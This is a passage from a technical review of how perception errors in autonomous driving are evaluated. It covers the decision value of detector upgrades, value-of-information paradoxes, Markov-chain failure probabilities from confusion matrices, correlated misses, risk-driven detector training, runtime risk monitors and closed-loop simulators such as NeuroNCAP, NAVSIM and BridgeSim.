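| Random choice | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

PKL's 0.87 is partly due to the same network producing both the score and the plan used to judge it. Its other two results have wide intervals, 0.13 to 0.54 for the recorded drive and 0.01 to 0.43 for braking, and the braking interval includes the result of random choice. Both metrics are good at predicting how detections will change this planner's path but much worse at predicting whether the new path is better.

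The recorded drive is also an imperfect standard, because the driver could often have taken another path just as safely. PKL's planner also predicts the recorded path less accurately than a constant-velocity assumption does, and its training data included 62 of the 85 scenes.

The risk-weighted error has the best braking result in the table, but its lead depends on the corrected positions. With positions estimated from the image, it captures 0.23 of the gain, compared with 0.29 for PKL and 0.27 for TIP. PKL and TIP change when an object's estimated distance changes, whereas the risk-weighted error depends only on which objects the detector found.

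No single score can rank frames correctly for every planner. In 79 frames, the upgrade changed the loss of both the braking controller and PKL's planner, and in 40 of those it lowered one's loss and raised the other's.

### Choosing upgrades before seeing the result

A car has to decide whether to run the more compute-intensive detector before knowing what it will find. Cong and Luong trained a gradient-boosted model (a combination of many small decision trees) to predict V from the lighter detector's output, the image and the car's motion. They fitted it on 537 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 228 others. Upgrading the 20% of frames that the model ranked highest removed 12.7% of the braking loss, compared with 27.9% for the oracle. The interval is wide, from 2.1% to 30.0%, and 59% of the gain came from one scene.

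When the model was trained on the same inputs to predict four measures of better detection instead of V, it removed between −3.3% and 0.8% of the loss. The training target therefore mattered a great deal for this model, but other kinds of model showed no such clear difference. The skill also did not transfer between cities. A model fitted on Boston scenes did no better than random choice in Singapore, and vice versa.

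The prediction also takes time. Calculating the model's full set of inputs takes 18% to 19% as long as running the slower detector, which nearly uses up a time budget for upgrading a fifth of the frames. Using a smaller set of inputs removed 9.1% of the loss within that budget, with an interval that starts at zero.

### Why more information can hurt a planner

Better perception can have negative value, which may seem paradoxical. Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory measures the value of information by how much it improves decisions, and for an ideal decision maker that value is never negative on average.

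1. Without the information, the decision maker chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.
2. With it, they can choose a different action for each thing they might learn.
3. They can still ignore what they learn and take the original action, so the best policy with the information cannot have a higher expected loss than the best policy without it.

Philosophers call a version of this result Good's Theorem. Pruss (2026) points out that the theorem is obviously false for someone who chooses imperfectly, since they may respond badly to what they learn.

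Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance of a stopped object ahead. An unnecessary stop has a loss of 1, a collision has a loss of 100, and a correct action has no loss. Without a detector, the expected loss is 0.9 for braking and 10 for driving on, so the car should brake. Now add a detector that reports 90% of real objects and gives a false alarm in 10% of clear scenes. If it reports nothing, the chance of an object is still 0.01/0.82, or about 1.22%. The expected loss is then 1.22 for driving on and 0.99 for braking. An ideal planner would therefore brake whatever the detector reported, and its expected loss would stay at 0.9.

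A planner with a fixed rule to brake only when the detector reports an object does worse. False alarms add 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 to its expected loss and misses add 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, for a total of 1.09, compared with 0.9 without the detector. If the loss from a collision were 20, the same rule would be ideal and the detector would cut the expected loss from 0.9 to 0.29. Even then, in one scene out of a hundred, the car would hit an object that the detector missed and that it would have stopped for without a detector.

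Cong and Luong list how their experiment differs from the ideal case. They measure the result on each frame separately, whereas the theorem concerns an average. The output that takes more resources to produce replaces the other one, so the planner cannot combine the two. The planner also applies a fixed rule, which may not make the best use of the output. Negative values therefore don't show that the more resource-intensive output contains less information, and some of the harm might disappear if engineers redesigned the planner to suit it.

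### The truck and the hidden vehicle

Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, shows that even perfectly accurate perception can have negative value. In one example, a car is considering a move into the lane on its left, where a truck hides a vehicle one lane further left. The hidden vehicle may be about to move right. The truck brakes 10% of the time. The hidden vehicle moves right 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes, because its move is often why the truck brakes.

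Staying in lane has a loss of 0. Changing lanes has a loss of −1 (a benefit) if the truck brakes and the hidden vehicle stays where it is. In every other case, changing lanes is unsafe and has a loss of 1.

| What the car takes into account | Its estimate of the loss from changing lanes | Choice | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how often each event happens | 0.92 | Stay | 0 |
| Truck is braking, hidden vehicle moves 15% of the time | −0.85 + 0.15 = −0.70 | Change lanes | −0.40 + 0.60 = 0.20 |
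| Truck is braking, hidden vehicle moves 60% of the time | −0.40 + 0.60 = 0.20 | Stay | 0 |

In the second row, the car sees the truck correctly but does not consider why the truck is braking. This mistake lowers the value of the outcome by 0.20 in the 10% of cases where the truck brakes, so observing the truck has an expected value of −0.02. If the car predicts the hidden vehicle from the truck's behaviour, it makes the right choice again. Xu proves that perception and prediction together never have negative value, because a policy that uses both could always ignore what it observes. The same argument applies to an ideal decision maker.

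The fault in this example is in the car's planner, so detecting the truck more accurately would not fix it. A team that saw only the negative value might wrongly blame the detector. To find the cause, the team would have to run the planner on the labelled objects and check whether it still made a bad decision.

### From one decision to a drive

Decision value covers a single step. It assumes the car reached the same place whichever detector it used, and it doesn't measure what happens next.

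Cong and Luong tested whether V was linked to closed-loop driving in nuPlan. They started pairs of simulated drives from recorded moments where V was not zero. One drive used the output that takes more compute for the first step and the output that takes less afterwards, and the other used the lower-compute output throughout. They compared the safety loss over the next eight seconds. With PDM-Closed, 193 pairs ran for the full eight seconds, and the single upgrade made no difference in 64% of them. V correctly predicted the better drive in 57% of the other 70 pairs. The interval runs from 41% to 73%, so the result is compatible with chance. The simulation took its detection errors from the recorded images, so they did not change with the car's new position.

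A test in the driving simulator CARLA was no more decisive. Upgrading one frame changed the braking loss over the next eight seconds by a median of 83, but two runs with identical settings differed by a median of 63. Only 6 of the 172 upgrades had an effect larger than 95% of the differences between identical runs, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance.

Repeated upgrades give clearer evidence. In the test by Pham Cong and colleagues, also simulated in CARLA, processing every image at 960 pixels instead of 320 cut preventable collisions from 1.5% to 1.1% of drives. Their selective method cut them to 0.4%. The difference between 1.1% and 0.4% is not statistically significant, but the method's reduction in unnecessary hard stops is. The method repeats its choice at every step of the drive, so its success supports allocating computation according to its effect on the decision, but does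 not show that the value calculated for any one frame predicts the outcome of the drive.

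## From detector error rates to the probability of a system failure

Decision loss measures how bad one action is at one moment. A safety requirement, such as always stopping at a crossing where someone is waiting, applies to the car's whole approach, during which the detector gives many readings and the car can often recover from a wrong one. Engineers can calculate the probability that the car breaks the requirement if they know how often the detector makes each error and how the controller responds to each reading.

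### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used a detector's error rates to calculate the probability of a system failure for a car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The road is divided into 65 cells, and the pavement is beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. Its speed is a whole number of cells per step and can change by at most 1 per step.

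The detector's errors come from a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each reading for each true class. One of the matrices in the paper is:

| Reading | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats every detector reading as true. When the detector reports a pedestrian, the car slows to a stop in cell 56. It slows to speed 1 for another object and accelerates to its top speed for an empty pavement.

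1. Fix what is really on the pavement.
2. For each state of the car (its cell and speed), find the controller's move after each possible reading.
3. Give each move the total probability of the readings that lead to it. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of passing from one to another.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement. A program called a model checker does this.

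The model checker needs the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the pedestrian, the requirement is

always (pedestrian present → the car is before cell 56, or stopped in cell 56)

Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at speed 10. Slowing at every step takes it 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56, so it cannot afford a single step without slowing. In the first nine steps, the readings "pedestrian" and "other object" both slow the car. In the tenth, only "pedestrian" stops it. The probability of meeting the requirement is

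(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

The paper prints this as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced. A car with a top speed of 1 has to identify the pedestrian correctly only at the last step, so its probability is 10/15, or 0.67. For this car, mistaking the pedestrian for another object is harmless until the last step, but the confusion matrix counts the mistake equally at every step.

The calculation also shows that with higher recall and lower precision, the car stops more reliably for pedestrians but also more often for other objects and empty pavements. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising recall or precision alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

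### Distance and groups of objects

A single matrix assumes that the detector performs equally well at every distance. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) measured a separate matrix for each 10 m band, and the chain uses the one for the car's current distance. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, gives the counts for PointPillars on the nuScenes validation set. Those counts give the following shares of objects found and classified correctly.

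| Distance | Pedestrians | Vehicles and other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | – | 62% |

The pooled figure for obstacles is 76%, which is too low for near obstacles and too high for far ones. Distance affects this detector's results for pedestrians much less.

Counting objects one by one can also record misses that don't affect what the car does. If five people wait together and the detector finds only one, the matrix records four misses, although the car would stop anyway. Badithela and colleagues therefore also built matrices whose classes are statements the planner acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian in this band". A band with one detected pedestrian then counts as correct, however many others the detector missed.

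Judging a whole distance band at once can be too generous to the detector. With a LiDAR that covers all directions, each band is a ring around the car, so detecting a pedestrian behind the car can make up for missing one in front. The thesis chapter divides each ring into patches about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car, and checks the detector's output in each patch. Within 10 m, the detector was correct for 72% of the rings that held only pedestrians, but for only 65% of such patches. Using patches gave a probability of stopping correctly that fell between the results from counting objects and counting whole rings.

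The 2023 paper applied the method to YOLOv3, a camera detector, on 85 nuScenes scenes. YOLOv3 detected 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 m, and even at a top speed of 1, the car had only about a 20% probability of meeting its requirement. Using distance bands roughly doubled that probability at low speeds. Badithela and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the detector having been trained on other data and to the lack of tracking.

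Two choices in that paper make the result less strict than it looks. Its matrix leaves out detections that match no labelled object, so an empty crossing is always classified as empty and false detections never stop the car. The printed requirement is also only that the car have zero speed whenever it is in the cell before the crossing, so a car moving at two cells per step could satisfy it by skipping that cell.

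### Working backwards to a requirement on the detector

The same analysis can also derive the minimum detection rate needed to meet a target for the car. In an example from the thesis chapter, P is the probability that the car behaves correctly when there is a pedestrian, r is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises, and d is the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10 units.

1. The system must achieve P ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d).
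2. Simulating the controller with many different matrices gives P ≥ 1.58r − 0.622, provided r is at least 0.6.
3. The detector therefore meets the target if 1.58r − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), which simplifies to r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The detector has to recognise 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 77% at a distance of 4. Beyond about 6.7, the minimum of 60% from the second step applies. A perception team can test its detector against these figures without running the controller. The target is only illustrative, since it falls to zero at a distance of 10. The line in the second step is also a fit to sampled matrices, so a detector with an unusual pattern of errors could do worse.

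Later work extends the analysis to longer drives. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces a fixed sequence of scenarios to one failure probability for each starting state, then finds every mix of starting states that keeps the overall probability below a limit. For example, a car might fail 0.1% of the time when it enters a stretch of road in the centre of its lane and 5% of the time when it enters near the edge. Its overall failure rate then stays below 1% as long as it enters near the edge at most 18% of the time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds visibly more accidents with a perception failure rate of 1 in 1,000 than with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

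### Misses that persist

The chain draws a new reading at every step, independently of earlier ones. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and the car has five frames to detect it. If misses are independent across frames, the chance of missing the object in all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If a miss in the first frame always persists, the chance is 10%. Every row in the table below has the same per-frame miss rate, so a confusion matrix would not distinguish them.

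| How misses occur | Chance of missing the object in all five frames |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.001% |
| 55% of frames in fog (one drive in ten), 5% otherwise | 0.5% |
| After a miss, a 50% chance of missing the next frame | 0.6% |
| After a miss, a 90% chance of missing the next frame | 6.6% |
| A miss always persists | 10% |

The fog row assumes that frames within each drive are independent. Even so, averaging over the weather makes the calculation understate the true chance by a factor of 500. Leaving a condition out of the model can therefore have the same effect as correlated errors.

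The probability that the detector misses all five frames is at most 10%, its per-frame miss rate, because it cannot miss all five more often than it misses any one of them. The lower bound is zero. Both are Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit the probability of a joint event when only the separate probabilities are known.

Real misses persist across frames. In the nuScenes scene examined by Kaul and colleagues, the detector missed the same car for 38 frames in a row. If misses were independent between frames, a detector with a 50% miss rate would miss the car in all 38 frames only about once in 275 billion attempts.

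Assuming that readings are independent can also make the car look less safe than it is. The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable readings in a row, so it stops correctly with a probability of only 0.089 if the readings are independent. If its first reading persisted throughout, that probability would be 0.67. The direction of the error depends on whether the controller needs one good reading or an unbroken run of them.

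One remedy is to model how long misses last. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models misdetections with a continuous-time Markov chain, in which a miss begins and ends at random moments. The paper uses this model to establish the stability of a class of driving systems and applies the result to adaptive cruise control. An engineer would still need sequences of frames to measure the rates at which misses begin and end.

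### Limited data and rare failures

A measured matrix is an estimate. If the 152 pedestrians near the YOLOv3 car were independent cases, a detection rate of 20% would have a 95% interval of about 15% to 27%. But many of these pedestrians may be the same people in successive frames, which would make the uncertainty larger.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that the distance-based matrix ignores this uncertainty and the variation in performance within each distance band, so the method could pass an unsafe car. They replace each probability in the chain with an interval that allows for both, and the model checker then reports the worst case. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting safety estimate is no higher than the true value. In tests of automatic braking, including one with the detector YOLO11 in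 the CARLA simulator, simpler methods overestimated safety but theirs did not. The model covers only detectors that report whether an obstacle is present and controllers that do not use earlier readings.

Intervals cannot make up for missing data. According to the thesis chapter, such applications often require success probabilities between 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁹. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A chain can produce a figure that small from far less data by multiplying larger probabilities, but the figure then depends on assuming independence.

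### Training a detector to avoid costly errors

Estimates of each error's consequences can also guide training, where they don't have to be exact. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) defines the risk ρ(s, ε) as the future cost of making perception error ε in state s, assuming that later errors follow a simple random model. The cost can be averaged over all outcomes or only over the worst ones.

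- They add it to the training loss, which becomes the ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, ε), where λ sets its weight.
- They collect more training images from states where an error matters most, measured by the highest risk of any error in that state minus the risk of making no error.

Their introductory example is a camera that helps a controller balance a pendulum. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, overestimating the lean by 0.2 still produces a push in the right direction. Underestimating it by 0.2 makes the pendulum look upright, so the controller does nothing. An ordinary squared-error loss penalises both errors equally. With that loss, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 steps out of a possible 500. Adding the risk to the loss raised the average to 492 steps at the best of five settings and 391 at the worst.

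The main test involved aircraft that use a camera to avoid each other. Missing another aircraft matters most when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision, and little once the collision is inevitable. Corso and colleagues trained YOLOv5 detectors on 10,000 simulated images each and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would bring the aircraft dangerously close without an avoiding manoeuvre. Choosing the training images by risk cut these near-collisions by 33%, and using both techniques cut them by 37%. The usual scores barely reflected this gain. On a uniform sample of images, the ordinary detector had a recall of 0.38 and a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.39 and 0.79 for the detector trained with both techniques.

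The trained detectors ran in the simulation, so any tendency for their misses to persist over time affected the result. The encounters were simple, with both aircraft flying straight until one took avoiding action. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, which rules out systems that filter readings over time. Corso and colleagues stress that it gives no safety guarantee.

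### Estimating the risk during a drive

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor that runs while the car is driving and estimates whether a current perception failure is dangerous, which cannot be determined from error rates measured in advance.

1. A fault detector notices an inconsistency, such as an obstacle that the radar reports and the camera does not.
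2. A generator builds a plausible alternative to the perceived scene, in this case one with the obstacle in it.
3. A forecasting model samples possible futures for both scenes, with the car following its current plan, and gives each future a danger cost.
4. The monitor sets a threshold θ that a share p of the perceived scene's futures stay below, and estimates the relative scenario risk:

R = probability (cost in plausible scene > θ, given cost in perceived scene ≤ θ)

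The monitor samples the two scenes separately, so it can't measure how their costs vary together. Instead, it uses the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds to find the lowest possible R and raises an alarm if that value exceeds 0.9. Suppose 95% of the perceived futures but only 5% of the plausible ones have costs below θ. Before any allowance for sampling error, R is at least 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 0.95, so the alarm sounds. If the failure involves a distant parked car, the two sets of costs are nearly the same and the alarm stays off.

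Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 hand-designed nuPlan scenarios with inserted perception failures, 24 of which ended in a collision. With p = 0.99, it detected 22 of the collisions and raised five false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.86. The next-best method, which compared collision probabilities, scored 0.43. The perception zones of Topan and colleagues scored 0.39 because they flagged most of the harmless failures. The monitor's alarms came a mean of 4.72 seconds and a median of 3.03 seconds before the collision.

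The published guarantee does not cover the best setting, p = 0.99. With 1,000 samples, the formula adds a sampling margin of 0.039 to p, so the threshold would have to be above 102.9% of the samples. This is impossible, so the guaranteed lower bound on R is zero. A valid threshold would require about 15,000 samples. At p = 0.95, where 1,000 samples can give a bound above zero, the F1 score was 0.79.

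The test also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is noticing the failure in the first place. Antonante and colleagues made the plausible scenes by adding slight noise to the true ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m in position, so the monitor always received a nearly correct version of whatever the perception model had got wrong. On the road, the fault detector cannot notice a failure by comparing sensors if they all miss the same object.

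## Driving in simulation with the perception model in the loop

The failure probabilities in the previous section depend on an assumed pattern of errors, such as an independent reading at every step. In a closed-loop simulation, the evaluator runs the actual perception model while a simulated car drives. The length of each miss then comes from the model's behavior rather than from an assumption, and the car's response to a miss changes its later sensor inputs.

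### One turn of the loop

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, turned nuScenes recordings into a simulator that repeats five steps.

1. A renderer draws what the cameras would see from the ego vehicle's current position.
2. The driving model detects objects in these images and plans a path.
3. A controller converts the path into a steering angle δ and an acceleration a.
4. A vehicle model moves the ego vehicle forward by one time step.
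5. The simulator moves the other road users, and the cycle begins again.

Step 4 uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as a front and a rear wheel a distance L apart. For a car at position (x, y) with heading θ and speed v, the equations are

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a

Suppose a misplaced object makes a car with a wheelbase of L = 2.8 m steer 1 degree too far to the right at 10 m/s. Its heading changes by 3.6 degrees per second, which puts it 0.3 m off course after one second and 2.8 m after three. If the next plan corrects the steering, the car only wobbles slightly. If the detector repeats the error, the car ends up most of a lane away from its proper path, and its camera images show the road from an angle that may be missing from the detector's training data. Detection can then get worse, which pushes the car further off course. A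 test on single recorded frames would count the same position error in both cases and would never include the off-course view.

### What is real in each kind of simulator

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It divides a test into six parts that can each be real or simulated: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's physical response, and the onboard computer with its driving software. The main kinds of simulator differ most in the images and the traffic.

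| Kind | Images | Other road users | Perception model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine (CARLA) | Drawn from hand-made 3D models | Controlled by software | Runs on drawn images |
| Object list (nuPlan) | None | Replayed or controlled by software | Replaced by true objects, with or without added errors |
| Re-rendered recording (NeuroNCAP, AlpaSim) | Rendered from a reconstruction of a real drive | Replayed, scripted or controlled by software | Runs on rendered images |
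| Generative world model (DriveArena, OmniDreams) | Generated by a neural network | Replayed in DriveArena | Runs on generated images |

In the CARLA simulator, the designer controls the weather and every pedestrian, and has the true position of each object. Bench2Drive, a public CARLA test, has 220 routes and 44 interactive scenarios. Pham Cong and colleagues also used CARLA to measure how their selective method affected collisions. But a detector trained on photographs may fail on rendered images, and if engineers retrain it for CARLA, they are no longer testing the detector that runs in the car.

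nuPlan avoids the problem of artificial images by giving the planner a list of objects. An evaluator who wants to study perception adds errors to the list, as Tanaka and colleagues did by shifting the objects. Such tests are quick and show exactly which error caused the change. The drawback is that the evaluator has to invent the errors, and a uniform shift or a random deletion does not behave like a real detector, whose misses tend to persist.

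A re-rendered recording keeps the look of a real street. NeuroNCAP uses a neural radiance field, a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from recorded images and can draw it from new viewpoints. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 nuScenes sequences and placed another vehicle on a collision course, so that the ego vehicle would hit it after about four seconds if neither changed its motion. The other vehicle is stationary in the ego lane, approaches head-on, or crosses from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes and scored it as

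score = 5 if there is no collision, otherwise 4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed)

The reference speed is the impact speed if the ego vehicle does nothing. A car that reduces the impact speed from 10 m/s to 4 m/s therefore scores 2.4. The end-to-end model UniAD hit the stationary vehicle in 87.8% of runs when it followed its network's planned path. The head-on scenario remained hard for later models. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 out of 5, the best for that scenario at the time.

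Generative world models produce each new camera frame with a neural network, so they don't need a reconstruction of the street. *DriveArena* (2024) was an early platform of this kind. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a newer one, OmniDreams, to test a planner on 90 four-second events from downtown driving. They chose half of the events because the planner had failed them in open loop. Fine-tuning the planner on human driving raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.784 and its closed-loop success rate from 82.2% to 84.4%, because it no longer stalled. But the number of events with collisions rose from four (4.4%) to seven (7.8%).

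A small speed error helps explain the extra collisions. When Zhu and colleagues held the camera image fixed, the first part of each new plan was 0.64 m/s faster than the car's current speed, compared with 0.18 m/s before fine-tuning. The car replans from its current speed every 0.53 seconds, so the extra speed accumulates. Seven replans would add 4.5 m/s if nothing else slowed the car. The open-loop score barely reflects this error, since making the first part of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001 on average.

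### Between single frames and a full drive

Some tests simulate the consequences of a plan without rendering a new image at every step. In the *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark, the model plans once from a real recorded frame. A simple overhead simulation then carries out the plan for four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The model gets no new images and cannot revise its plan, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes the test as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

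The result is the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose its path:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
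- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the vehicle comes too close in time to a collision and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits and 0 otherwise.

If a phantom object makes the car stop after a fifth of the possible distance, smoothly and far from other traffic, the score is (1 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.67. If the detector misses a stopped car and the ego vehicle hits it, the score is zero. Unlike mAP, the PDM score separates errors by their consequences. But it treats every error in the starting frame as if it lasted four seconds, so a detector that would have found the stopped car in the next frame still scores zero.

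Most recorded driving is too easy to reveal such differences. On unfiltered data, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The benchmark therefore leaves out scenes where this rule scores above 80%. It also leaves out scenes where the human path scores below 80%, which often have faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored 22% and the human drivers 95%.

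Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a test of recovery. Their method became the second version of NAVSIM.

1. The model plans from the real frame, and the simulation carries out the plan for four seconds. This gives a score s₁ and an endpoint.
2. The model then plans again from several rendered views near the place where the human driver ended up. The team prepares these views in advance, spacing them 0.5 m apart across the road and 5 m apart along it.
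3. Each rendered view i gets its own score. The evaluator averages these scores into s₂, giving more weight to views that start close to the model's endpoint.
4. The final score is s₁ × s₂.

The weight of a view at distance d from the endpoint is

w = exp(−d² / (2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

If the model's plan ends exactly at one view and 0.5 m from another, and all other views are far away, the weights are 1 and 0.29. If the model scores 0.9 and 0.3 from these views, s₂ is 0.77. A model that also scored 0.9 in the first stage would get 0.69 overall. The lower score from the neighbouring view counts against the model because a slight deviation would have put the car there.

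Cao and colleagues compared the method with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan, using 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The method called the planner an average of 13 times per scenario instead of 80, and the correlation stayed above 0.85 with a quarter of the rendered views. All 83 planners received true object lists, so the correlation shows that the method ranks planners much as nuPlan does, but not whether it ranks perception models correctly.

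### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores differ

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing models in the same simulator, *BridgeSim*, to find the causes of the gap. BridgeSim takes road layouts and traffic from recordings or CARLA and renders the camera images with a graphics engine. Its driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average of frame scores similar to NAVSIM's. The table shows results for eight-second drives on 421 difficult scenes.

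| Driver | Driving score | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, recorded | 91.1 | 98.9 |
| openpilot | 64.8 | 82.2 |
| RAP | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 61.3 |
| UniAD, trained in CARLA | 31.0 | 55.3 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes. The first is observational shift: the images look different from those in training, so perception fails before planning begins. The second is objective mismatch: the model is trained to match a complete path several seconds long, but in a closed-loop drive it carries out only the beginning of each path before planning again, and other drivers may react to what it does.

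One study measured observational shift by changing only the appearance of the images and keeping the traffic the same. The planned paths became much worse, but a network that translated the image features back into their familiar form recovered most of the loss. The study then examined objective mismatch by comparing open-loop scores with results from closed-loop drives of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The correlation fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the path the models had learned to plan. The study concludes that objective mismatch is the main cause.

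Their remedy supports that conclusion less strongly than its results suggest. It uses a new scoring rule to pick the best of a model's candidate paths, and keeps the old path if no new one is better. Together with the image correction, this raised RAP's driving score from 52.1 to 80.9. But the rule assumes access to an accurate map and the motion of nearby vehicles, so part of the gain may come from information that the model's perception did not provide.

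How much observational shift matters also depends on the renderer. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguished the same two causes in a simulator that re-renders real recordings, and found that the changed images had a minor effect in open-loop tests. BridgeSim's graphics engine produces images that look less like photographs, which probably explains much of the difference.

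### From simulated roads to real ones

A simulator can hide failures that would occur on the road, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or produce failures that would not, which they call a false alarm. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 94% report some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 measure more than one of four things: sensor or perception accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that only compares simulated images with real ones cannot show whether a visible difference would change the result of a driving test.

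The most direct way to check a renderer is to run a model on both real and rendered images of the same scenes. Ljungbergh and colleagues did this for UniAD and a similar model, VAD, leaving out pedestrians. Cao and colleagues did it for LTF, a camera-based planner that also labels the road and vehicles on an overhead map. For LTF, the table gives the mean IoU of this map and the extended PDM score that pseudo-simulation uses.

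| | Real images | Rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, NDS | 0.490 | 0.489 |
| UniAD, path error after 3 s (m) | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| VAD, NDS | 0.449 | 0.413 |
| VAD, path error after 3 s (m) | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| LTF, mean IoU of the map | 46.0 | 37.6 |
| LTF, planning score | 62.3 | 61.0 |

LTF's perception score fell by 18% but its planning score fell by only 2%, so most of the errors that rendering introduced did not affect the plan. VAD's path error grew by 15%.

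These comparisons cover only the recorded viewpoints, because no real image exists to compare with once the car leaves the recorded path. When LTF started from the displaced viewpoints of pseudo-simulation, its planning score fell to 44.2 while its map score barely changed, at 36.9. Cao and colleagues infer that the unfamiliar position, not the rendering, caused the drop. That is plausible, but an average over the whole map could easily miss one badly rendered car in the ego vehicle's path.

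Rendered images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. According to *Argus* (2026), the simulator AlpaSim therefore keeps the car within 4 m of that path on either side. This limit excludes the worst images, but also the larger departures that a serious perception error might cause. Zhao and colleagues found faults in other simulators. In DriveArena, lane markings differed between cameras and junctions changed shape from one moment to the next. In HUGSIM, which re-renders recordings, driving models often mistook blurred patches around moving vehicles for obstacles. An evaluator who did not look at the images would record these mistakes as false positives of the detector.

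Simulated traffic also introduces errors. In a replayed recording, the car behind keeps its recorded speed even if the ego vehicle brakes for a phantom, and may drive through the ego vehicle. NAVSIM does not count such rear-end collisions as the ego vehicle's fault, so its scoring does not penalise the main danger of a phantom. Software-controlled cars can react, but they often follow simple rules, such as keeping strictly to the centre of their lanes in Cao and colleagues' test. How these cars behave can change scores considerably. In BridgeSim, RAP scored 60.0 when they kept a safe gap and 51.8 when some of them drove aggressively. *DriveE2E* accepts traffic that cannot react in exchange for realistic paths and repeatable tests.

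Even the way a simulator moves the car can change the result. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, ran the same model on 288 scenes in two ways. It scored 0.787 when the simulator placed the car exactly on its planned path, and 0.697 when a controller and a vehicle model followed the path as closely as they could. For three of the five models they tested, further training appeared to help under one method but not the other.

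Simulation lets evaluators test dangerous events without waiting for them. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road. But a collision rate in selected scenarios leaves out how often each scenario occurs, so it is not a rate per kilometre. NeuroNCAP omits pedestrians from its collision scenarios because its renderer can handle only rigid objects. It also cannot render rain accurately. Its creators consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

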